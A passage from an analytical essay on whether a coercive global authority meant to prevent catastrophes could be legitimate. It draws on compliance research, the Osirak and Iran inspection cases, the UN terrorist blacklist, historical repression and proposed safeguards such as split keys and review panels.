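Even if a world despot never had to answer for how he came to power, he would still have to find hidden laboratories, and people who feared or hated him might not help. Legitimacy could therefore help a stabilising capacity succeed, although it is not part of the definition of one. If it does, the inspectorate's director has a practical reason to stop threatening scientists' families, even if moral reasons do not move him.

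Only perceived legitimacy could affect an authority's power to prevent catastrophe, because people act on what they believe. An authority with no right to rule might work smoothly as long as it hid its crimes. False rumours might also cause a rightful authority to fail. An authority that uses illegitimate means therefore loses support only if people find out, and the loss matters only if the authority needs something from them that it cannot take by force.

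### Fear, interest and belief

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the political scientist Ian Hurd (1999) distinguishes three reasons why a person or a state may obey a rule: they fear punishment, they think obeying serves their own interests, or they believe the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. A driver may stop at a red light because he has seen a police car or because he does not want to hit a lorry. If he also stops when nobody is around, he probably believes that he should.

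Hurd expects a system that relies mainly on coercion to spend enormous sums on surveillance and enforcement, and to get little compliance when nobody is watching. Coercion also causes resentment, so each use of it makes people less likely to comply voluntarily the next time. People who obey out of self-interest cost less to control, but they will stop as soon as disobeying benefits them more, whereas people who believe in a rule mostly police themselves.

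Convincing people that an authority is legitimate is not always the most efficient way to get them to comply. According to Ian Hurd, legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run but fewer in the long run. An authority with only a few hours to stop someone from using a weapon recipe posted by a blogger has no time to win the world's trust first.

Max Weber argues in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that custom, personal advantage and personal loyalty, even together, are not reliable enough to sustain a system of command. Normally people must also believe that the system is legitimate. A ruler may need this belief most among his own officials, since Weber thinks a ruler's position is fairly unstable if they serve him only for material gain.

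Belief in the authority's legitimacy would not restrain the few people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". A man who wants to blow up a city will not hold back because he thinks the police have a right to rule. But whether his sister, landlord or chemical supplier reports him may depend partly on their opinion of the police.

### Does belief make people comply?

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. They asked how often people had broken six laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting, whether they felt obliged to obey the law, and how they regarded the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as more legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler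 allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. The effect was modest, and people's own sense of right and wrong predicted their behaviour better. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts between the two interviews, fair treatment improved their view of the authorities more than a favourable result did.

Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger (2019) pooled 64 studies of this kind and found that people who believed in the law's legitimacy tended to comply more. The link between fair treatment and compliance was less consistent. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) instead pooled evaluations of police programmes meant to treat people more fairly or to increase legitimacy. The odds that people would comply or cooperate were about 1.6 times as high under these programmes. That would raise compliance from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent, or from 90 per cent to about 94 per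 cent. Even 94 per cent is far below what an authority would need against a weapon that one person could use.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, object that researchers have not shown that trust in the police causes people to obey the law. Law-abiding people may think well of the police because they have had little trouble with them. Officers may be ruder to people who are already hostile. A neighbourhood's history may shape both its residents' opinions and their behaviour. In each case, a survey can find that trust and compliance go together even if greater trust would not make anyone more law-abiding.

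Experiments can separate these possibilities, but their results are mixed. In Queensland, Australia, officers who followed a courteous script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests left drivers with a better opinion of the police, at least among the small minority who returned the questionnaire. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers who met specially instructed officers were less satisfied than those who met other officers.

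In a trial that David Weisburd and colleagues published in 2022, police in three American cities gave some officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to randomly chosen crime hot spots. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other hot spots, but residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not clearly change. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime without making residents see the police as more legitimate. The officers also made far fewer arrests, so they may have started fewer fights.

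Nearly all this research concerns ordinary offences in countries with elected governments. Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq (2010) studied a closer case, interviewing 300 Muslim Americans in New York about counterterrorism. Those who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to report a possible terrorist threat. Nagin and Telep's objection applies here too, and people who tell an interviewer they would call the police might not report a relative.

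But people do sometimes report relatives. Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski killed three people in the United States with home-made bombs, and a very large federal investigation failed to find him. He lived alone in a Montana cabin and had no accomplices to inform on him. After newspapers published his manifesto, his brother David recognised its ideas and phrasing and went to the authorities. David hoped to save lives without sending his brother to his death, and he felt betrayed when prosecutors sought the death penalty. Someone in David's position who expected secret police to torture the suspect or arrest the whole family might well have kept quiet.

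### What kind of world government would people accept?

For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli (2024) surveyed people in 17 countries and randomly varied how they described the proposed government. Support was higher for a government that was democratic and limited to global problems such as war and climate change. Most people favoured that version in nearly every country, with the United States as the main exception.

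They assigned the descriptions at random, so the differences in support must come from the descriptions. This is better evidence of cause than Tyler's survey, but it concerns attitudes, not behaviour. Respondents did not have to pay a tax, admit an inspector or accept a decision that went against their country. The results suggest that an authority would start with more goodwill if people could vote for it and if it kept to a short list of tasks. An authority that blackmails scientists in secret would have neither advantage once people discovered its methods.

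In *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, Robert Keohane (2006) explains why international bodies need such goodwill. They are slow and rely on states for money and troops, so they can rarely win acceptance by being more efficient than a national government. Instead, they have to make decisions in a way people find more acceptable. State policies in turn need at least passive support from the people they affect, even in non-democracies.

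But Keohane also points out that a powerful state acting alone has often made international cooperation possible. The monetary system set up after the Second World War depended on an American promise to exchange dollars for gold, and the UN approved its operations in Bosnia and Kosovo only after American or NATO forces had acted. Acceptable procedures may therefore help an institution last even if it began without them.

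### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was subject to international inspection. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The Osirak raid succeeded completely as a bombing, but its longer-term results were mixed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to a bomb. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

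Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 his scientists had begun work on turning nuclear material into a weapon, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without discovering the hidden work, some of which took place at the same complex they visited.

One case cannot show what would have happened without the raid. Iraq was at war with Iran, and Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, perhaps with a working reactor to help him. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* calls the general record inconclusive. Strikes may halt a programme for a time, but they can also drive it underground and give the attackers a false sense of security.

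The Syrian case is more favourable to the attackers. In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials and, later, international inspectors identified as a probable reactor. Syria did not rebuild it. The country was poorer than Iraq had been and had relied heavily on North Korean help, so it was less able to start again. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and then refused their requests to return.

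Inspectors on the ground ended Iraq's nuclear programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors uncovered the nuclear programme within months, even though Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment, and officials once held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors succeeded because they had strong powers to search, intelligence from other states, and the backing of sanctions and the threat of more bombing. The Council had authorised all this, so the episode is evidence that coercion can secure access, but not that it could have done so without the Council's authority.

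### Iran after the strikes

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 show what bombing can do to an existing inspection system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In November 2024, it described Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as under safeguards and regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). Its inspectors worked in Iran almost every day before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

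On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. Vered Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that no inspector has seen the plant and that the agency does not know exactly where it is. The United States later joined the attacks. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

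Some inspectors went back, and by November 2025 they had inspected many of the sites that had not been attacked, the IAEA (2025) reported. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Five months later, inspectors had still visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, and the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

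At the end of November 2026 the two sides were still deadlocked. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Francois Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand to inspect sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

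The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent a bomb normally needs. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency no longer knows where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of control and does not show that anyone has diverted the uranium to a weapon.

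The bombing is only one reason for the gap. According to Crisis Group, Grossi complained in 2021 that Iran was seriously weakening the agency's knowledge of the programme by refusing access to monitoring equipment. The attacks also badly damaged the programme itself. In October 2026, Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. A government that cared only about how fast Iran could enrich more uranium might think the attacks had worked, even though they made it harder to account for every kilogram.

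It is hard to say how much of this is due to perceived legitimacy. Iranian officials complain that the agency is biased, but they also have an interest in keeping inspectors out, because a report on what survived could guide the next attack. Ian Hurd warns against relying on leaders' own accounts of their motives, since leaders may be trying to make their state look like a good citizen or a tough bargainer. The case shows more clearly that force can end cooperation than that disbelief in the agency's legitimacy can.

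The American government now offers 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times. The offer is an attempt to buy some of the knowledge that inspectors used to collect openly. Iran called the offer appalling and suggested that it could tempt inspectors to spy. An authority that pays for secrets may therefore find it harder to get inspectors admitted.

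A true stabilising authority could send soldiers to search the tunnels at Isfahan, which the attackers in 2025 did not do. It would depend less on Iran's permission, but soldiers who arrive after the bombing may still not find material that has already been moved.

### A blacklist that courts would not enforce

The Security Council's blacklist of suspected terrorists worked only if states froze the money of the people on it. In 2005, a European court rejected Yassin Kadi's challenge to the European Union's freeze on his assets, largely because it thought it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out the Council's orders. The European Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008. It held that a European law must respect the fundamental rights that European law protects, even when it carries out a UN decision, but it did not claim to overrule the Council. It gave the EU three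 months to correct the procedure before the annulment took effect.

The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons against him and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013. Governments could therefore face conflicting orders, with the Security Council requiring them to freeze the money and their own judges requiring them to release it. Courts in Britain and Canada had also objected to parts of the system, and the Council's monitoring experts warned that such cases could undermine the system.

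The Council had already tried a small reform in 2006, when it let listed people send removal requests to a UN office, but the office only passed them on. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson, who could collect information, talk to the listed person and report to the committee in charge of the list. From 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee voted to keep the person listed or one of them referred the matter to the full Council. Kadi used this procedure, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012. During the ombudsperson's first five years, most people whose cases she completed came off the list.

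The Council reformed the list mainly because it couldn't operate the list without other people. The judges objected to an unfair procedure, and would have reached the same decision even if every European had thought the Council legitimate. An authority that depends on states can therefore lose their help by using illegitimate means, even if the public has never heard of those means.

But the effect on the system's strength was limited. The list survived, and Kadi's money stayed frozen for most of the time he was in court. The ombudsperson deals only with the list of people linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people on other UN lists still lack that protection.

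### Repression that lasts

Many regimes have controlled people who did not accept them. Germany occupied most of France in 1940 and the rest later, and in some years it extracted more than a third of the country's national income. It did this with fairly few German police because French officials and workers mostly kept doing their jobs. Some believed in the new order, but many more worked for pay and out of fear of being shot. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman used this case, among others, to argue that a ruthless conqueror can profitably exploit an industrial society.

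Finding individuals, like collecting money, depended on local help. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for the Germans. When the Germans tried to round up the Jews of Denmark in October 1943, a German official leaked the plan, the Danish police gave the Germans little help, and ordinary people hid their neighbours and found boats. More than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. The short crossing to neutral Sweden and the local refusal to help the Germans both mattered a great deal.

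Even a hated police force can get information. Robert Gellately studied the files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in the Würzburg area and found that more than half of the cases he sampled on the persecution of Jews began with a tip from the public. Some informers wanted a rival's job or an ex-husband's flat, and others shared the regime's prejudices.

Such tips are often unreliable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces dropped leaflets in Afghanistan that promised large sums for terrorists. Afghan and Pakistani forces handed over many of the men later held at Guantánamo Bay, and some of them turned out to have no connection with terrorism. An authority that pays for names can end up with those of innocent people, and its officers may spend so long investigating them that they miss a real plotter.

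East Germany tried to control its people by watching them closely. In 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. At the same ratio, a global force would need 45 million staff and 90 million informants. The regime lasted 40 years, which might be long enough to get through a temporary danger, but the damage from its surveillance lasted longer. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) found that, long after the Stasi had gone, people in areas that had more informants trusted others less and earned less than people in areas that had fewer.

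Technology could reduce the number of people whose cooperation an authority needs. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) found that local governments in China that gained digital surveillance arrested more activists and spent less on public services, which dictators often use to buy off discontent. Xu argues that a ruler who can identify his opponents has less reason to keep everyone else content.

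In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local police bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that the technology made later protests less likely. But finding one person with a vial of a deadly pathogen is harder than deterring a crowd, so a system that deters protests may still miss that person. China also still uses many people for security. In Xinjiang, the authorities advertised about 90,000 security jobs in one year while building one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems.

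Bostrom describes the extreme case in a note about leaders who might kill much of their own population. Today, a leader who did this would probably cause a revolt and wreck his economy. A centralised AI police force could put down any revolt, and robots could do the work of the dead, so neither risk would deter him. Bostrom adds that the same technology would give him less reason to kill, because the police would keep him in power even if he killed no one, and the robots would produce enough for everyone to live well at little cost to him.

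The same reasoning applies to milder tyrants, who would no longer need their subjects to work, inform or agree. Weber thought a ruler could drop even the pretence of legitimacy if his staff shared his interests against the subjects and the subjects were helpless, though he would still need some basis for his staff's obedience. If machines made up the staff and reliably followed orders, the ruler would not need even that, and perceived legitimacy would no longer contribute to his success.

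Nobody has built such a system, and people would have to help him build it. Until the machines were ready, engineers could refuse to work on them, officials could leak the plans, and other states could try to stop him.

### Which dangers call for voluntary help?

How much a stabilising authority would depend on help varies with the type of vulnerability, and with how many failures the world could survive.

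Tips could matter a great deal against a Type-1 danger, where a few people could each cause mass destruction. Suppose again that the world contains 8,200 plotters, and that each has five acquaintances who notice something odd. If each acquaintance has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 59 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 3 per cent. The table shows how many plotters would escape detection, assuming that the acquaintances decide independently and the police act on every report.

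| Share of plotters whom surveillance misses | Nobody ever reports | 10% chance of reporting | 50% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,200 | 4,842 | 256 |
| 1 in 100 | 82 | 48 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In the "easy nukes" case, surveillance that missed one plotter in 100 would keep deaths far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, even if nobody reported anything. An authority with good enough freedom tags could therefore do without its subjects' trust, but one with poor surveillance or none would badly need their help.

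If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, missing even two or three plotters might be too many, so tips would remain valuable until surveillance was almost perfect. A plotter's colleagues are best placed to notice, because work on a weapon can look like work on a vaccine to outsiders. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The inspectorate's threats would frighten the colleagues whose tips it needs.

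Type-2a dangers, such as a safe first strike, come from a few powerful states. Public opinion matters less here than whether governments admit inspectors. The Iranian case suggests that an authority that can bomb a site but cannot enter it may destroy equipment and lose track of material. A power strong enough to occupy any country could inspect sites without permission, although it would still need loyal soldiers. Before it became that strong, its threats might push other states to arm faster, as Osirak's destruction seems to have pushed Iraq.

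With a Type-2b danger such as worse global warming, billions of people have to change what they do, but not all of them have to comply. Bostrom notes that polluters could be held to account after they emit, and that a few could escape without disaster. Fear and self-interest may therefore produce enough compliance. For 35 years the Chinese government limited how many children most couples could have, and enforced the limits with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Many families hid births from officials. The 2010 census counted about 13 million people without household registration, more than half of them because their births had broken the rules. Evasion on that scale, about 1 per cent of the population, would hardly matter to the climate. It is harder to make states take part. A weak authority would need their consent, while a dominant one could rely on sanctions or force.

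A Type-0 danger is an accident, so the authority would depend on researchers to admit doubts and report mistakes. Surveillance could record their laboratory work but would not reveal an error in a calculation that everyone believed. Fear makes people conceal their doubts and mistakes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, the secret police took hospital records, and the government did not admit the cause until 1992.

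## What conditions would make global coercion legitimate?

Soviet officials could blame the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat for 13 years because nobody outside the state could check. A world authority could mislead people in the same way and keep their trust. Outsiders need conditions they can test it against to find out whether it really has a right to rule.

### A standard for bodies without armies

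Buchanan and Keohane propose the fullest set of conditions. They had existing bodies in mind, such as the WTO and the UN Security Council. They offer their standard only "for the time being", because these bodies are new and people disagree about their purpose.

On their account, a global body is legitimate only if democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. A tyranny's consent adds no legitimacy, because a government with no right to rule can't give that right to another body. Even a democracy's consent may be less free than it looks. A small country, for example, would be badly hurt by staying out of the WTO.

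The body must also do reasonably well on three other criteria. *Minimal moral acceptability* means it does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. The secret inspectorate, which regularly threatens scientists' families, clearly fails this test. *Comparative benefit* means the body provides something people could not get without it. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a decent and feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it would not be too disruptive. *Institutional integrity* means the body's conduct roughly matches its announced goals and procedures. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while sanctions continued, did badly on this criterion. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks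 to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

Outsiders will find much of this hard to judge, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. If the seller of a used car won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can infer that something is wrong. Likewise, if a body persistently withholds the information outsiders need, they may presume that it is illegitimate, even if nobody has caught it doing wrong. Outsiders must also be able to dispute whom officials answer to. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been accountable to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that anyone considers the people its rules affect.

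Openness works partly because knowledge is scattered. Suppose a scientist notices that somebody has copied her files, a neighbour writes down a van's number plate, and a reporter has an old list of the inspectorate's vehicles. None of them knows much, but officials cannot predict when someone will combine the information, so they have a reason to behave.

Karlsson (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy*, objects that this treats political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. He would read the conditions as a list of different values, and ask how an institution justifies its authority and to whom. The objection is a good one, because two people could read all the inspectorate's files, agree that it halves the yearly risk of a plague, and still disagree about whether that is worth a camera in every laboratory.

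In *Just International Normative Structure* (Public Reason, 2012), Chong Un Choe makes the more practical complaint that Buchanan's accounts of legitimacy lack any mechanism for putting them into effect. Choe proposes to rely on due process and formal equality, which can apply in every country. For the scientist, that would mean an impartial judge, a chance to answer the accusation, and the same rules in Boston as in Dhaka, but somebody would still have to make a very powerful authority obey the judge.

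### Does a greater danger lower the bar?

Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception that the inspectorate's director would be quick to invoke. They say that in extraordinary circumstances a body might fail one or two of the three substantive conditions and still be legitimate. This might be so if there were no feasible alternative to the body, the world without it would be grim enough, and it were able and willing to correct its failure.

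The director can easily show that a plague would be grim, but he would find it harder to show that open inspections could not prevent it, or that a body which has never published a decision wants to reform. Buchanan and Keohane are most ready to excuse a lack of integrity when a body provides important protection for human rights, but that fault is much milder than blackmail.

Their standard may even be too low for a stabilising authority, because they designed it for bodies that generally do not wield coercive power and that need the consent of states for their major actions. A body that can coerce people must also justify the coercion. Keohane describes how people began to expect more of international bodies as these became more intrusive. Mexico stayed out of the main trade agreement until 1986 without giving up on economic development, and during the Cold War most states could count on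 some member's veto to protect them from the Security Council. Of the resolutions the Council passed between 1946 and 2002 under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it issue binding directives, 93 per cent came after the Cold War ended.

Erman (2018) argues that the standard for legitimacy should vary with what an institution does. She proposes five principles that take into account the different functions, such as monitoring, that bodies in global politics perform. *Legitimacy as the right to function* (Hilbrich, 2021) suggests a concept of legitimacy for institutions that neither coerce people nor create moral obligations.

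This approach fits a stabilising authority well, because such an authority would do several jobs. An office that collects reports of unusual diseases needs little more than competence and honesty. If it also decides which strains are too dangerous to study, it should hear from the scientists who study them. If it sends armed officers into laboratories, someone independent should be able to stop them. The authority could therefore have a right to collect reports without having a right to enter laboratories by force.

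A great danger is a good reason to relax the usual requirements for consent and delay. Nobody should have to wait for the last of 190 governments to sign a treaty before stopping a plague, and an inspector with one hour to act cannot hold a public hearing. But the danger is no reason to relax independent checks, which exist to catch the cases in which the authority is wrong about the danger. An authority that believes billions of lives are at stake will take harsher measures and do more harm if it is mistaken, so the requirements for evidence and review should be higher than usual.

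### Penalties for being wrong

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, suggest how such checks might work in war. They define preventive force as military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Much of the force a stabilising authority used would fit that definition.

Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its force proportionate. The state would face penalties if they were not. States that had opposed the action would have to answer for their claims too. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar checks.

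A strong state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Under the proposal, the state should therefore deposit the money with a third party beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. The state might also veto the penalties. To prevent this, the Council could agree in advance to treat decisions on the review as procedural, so that nine of its fifteen members could pass them and none could veto them.

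The two sets of penalties have to be in the right proportion. Suppose a state cares only about the penalties and thinks there is a probability *p* that a threat is real. Its penalty is *F* for supporting action against a threat that does not exist and *B* for blocking action against a real one. It will support action when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *B*).

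If the penalties for wrongly blocking an action and wrongly carrying it out are equal, the state will support the action only if it thinks the threat is more likely real than not. That might be sensible for a war, but it is far too cautious for searching a laboratory that has a 1 per cent chance of holding a lethal pathogen. For the state to support the search, the penalty for wrongly blocking it would have to be more than 99 times the penalty for wrongly carrying it out.

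A penalty for blocking also deters little if the catastrophe would leave nobody able to enforce it. Inspectors who rightly act on a 1 per cent chance will find nothing 99 times out of 100, so reviewers should punish false or careless claims rather than every search that finds nothing. The proposal partly allows for this by asking reviewers to consider whether the justification for using force was reasonable.

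Steven Lee disputes the underlying moral argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005). Anyone who shares Nozick's view that people may not be stopped before they have begun to do wrong will also have doubts, which reviewing the use of force afterwards will not remove.

Buchanan and Keohane later applied their general standard to the Security Council and judged it legitimate but badly flawed. It negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and its permanent members face few consequences for misusing their vetoes. But its peacekeeping does some good, and forces under UN command do not seem to abuse people's rights systematically. Buchanan and Keohane still denied that only the Council may authorise force, mainly because it has sometimes failed to act. Its inaction in Rwanda in 1994 contributed to a death toll of between 500,000 and 800,000.

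By then Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of the coalition of democracies. Russia and China might see it as a hostile alliance, and that could damage cooperation on trade and climate change. They preferred a contract in which a fragile democracy names in advance the states that may intervene if somebody overthrows it by force. Governments could make similar contracts to allow searches of laboratories. But they would let a legitimate government cancel its contract at any time, and the governments whose laboratories most needed searching might do so.

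### What the safeguards cost

Limiting preventive policing to acts that nearly everyone condemns, as Bostrom suggests, would stop officers from using freedom tags to hunt down tax evaders or critics of the government. But large majorities in some countries have also condemned blasphemy and homosexuality, so a treaty would have to list the forbidden acts in carefully chosen words. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, for example, also covered threats to the British economy, and in 2008 Britain used it to freeze the assets of an Icelandic bank that nobody had accused of terrorism.

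A narrow mandate makes the authority less reliable because it cannot list weapons that nobody has thought of yet. It may also take effect too late. Almost everyone condemns releasing a plague, but the authority may have to act earlier, when someone is growing a dangerous strain to study it, which some virologists would defend.

Structured transparency is meant to stop officials from misusing what surveillance reveals. When airport staff swab a bag, they learn whether it has traces of explosives but nothing about the letters inside. Bostrom hopes that surveillance could work similarly, with names and other details removed where possible. Cryptographers can also split a digital key among several independent parties, so that nobody can open a recording until enough of them agree.

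The number of key-holders who must agree affects how easily the authority can abuse its power and how quickly it can act. Suppose there are five key-holders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Key-holders who must agree | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that an urgent, proper request fails |
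|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five works well in both respects. But the figures hold only if the key-holders fail independently. If one government appoints them all, they may all approve the same improper request, and if a plotter cuts the network, they may all be unable to respond. Splitting the key also doesn't correct errors in the software that flags suspicious activity.

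Time limits are meant to prevent powers from outlasting the danger. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should need a larger majority each time it renews emergency powers, rising to 80 per cent. In a permanently vulnerable world, this would let just over a fifth of the members end everyone's protection, and someone planning an attack could wait until they did. It would be better to put time limits on particular measures. Permission to watch one laboratory might lapse after 90 days unless a judge renewed it, while the inspectorate continued.

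Independent review can stop baseless searches, but it takes time. Letting officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards can reduce the delay. In the United States, the attorney general can order emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. This arrangement would suit the case of the blogger with a weapon recipe. However, judges may approve almost everything. Between 1979 and 2012, the special court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders say that officials withdrew or corrected weak applications first. That may be true, but the judges normally heard only the government's side.

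Compensation gives officials a reason to avoid harming innocent people. If the inspectorate has to pay two million dollars whenever it closes a laboratory by mistake, it will close fewer of them on a hunch. It may also become too cautious, because it would pay for mistaken closures but not for a plague it failed to prevent. The member states could instead pay from a common fund, which would compensate the scientists without making officials too cautious, but would also do less to discourage mistaken closures.

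### Reasons that are too dangerous to publish

Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. This test is useful for most governments, because officials who have to hide their reasons usually have bad ones. It is less useful for an authority that controls dangerous technology, which may have to keep its reasons secret even when they are good.

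Buchanan and Keohane want a very strong but rebuttable presumption in favour of openness. They argue that better public discussion can correct the harm done by too much openness, while there is no democratic remedy for secret action by unaccountable officials. This argument fails for instructions for making a weapon, because public discussion cannot make people forget them.

The problem has already arisen on a small scale. In 2011, two research teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. But other scientists wanted those details to watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a practical way to give them only to people who needed them. The board supported publication after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both came out in 2012.

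Trying to suppress information can also confirm it. In 1979, the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources, and by suing, the government revealed that he had got something important right. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

However, an authority can usually publish some information and withhold the rest. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a secret only if people have openly debated and accepted the rule permitting it. An inspectorate that followed this principle could sort its information by how much harm it would do if misused.

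| Information | Who might misuse it | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's powers and procedures | Few people | Everyone |
| The number of searches, discoveries and mistakes | Few people | Everyone |
| Which laboratory it will search next | Anyone with something to hide | A judge, and everyone after the search |
| What a suspect has supposedly done | Her accomplices | A judge and the suspect |
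| How a strain could kill billions | Anyone able to make it | A small independent panel |

The inspectorate described earlier hides everything in the table, including the powers and procedures it could safely publish, and the danger of the pathogen does not justify that.

A suspect can often defend herself without learning how the weapon works. The inspectorate could tell a scientist that she ordered a certain piece of DNA on 3 May, and let her explain why, without telling her how that piece could make a virus deadlier. When evidence must stay secret from the suspect, British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the evidence and challenges it for her. After seeing the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss the case with her, and so might never learn of an innocent explanation she could have given. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees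 must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

Adding members to the panel that checks the most dangerous evidence would make its verdict more convincing, but each member might leak the evidence. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. With 20 members, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over ten years. With 1,000 members, it is 63 per cent in the first year alone. A panel small enough to be safe would have to persuade eight billion people who cannot see the evidence. Having rival governments appoint the members would help, because people would be more likely to believe a verdict on which an American and a Chinese scientist agreed.

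Technology can do some of the checking without revealing the secret to more people. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, provides software that compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences while keeping both encrypted. A customer whose order is refused still learns that it probably contained something on the list. Someone who could place thousands of trial orders might slowly reconstruct the list, so the system has to limit such orders.

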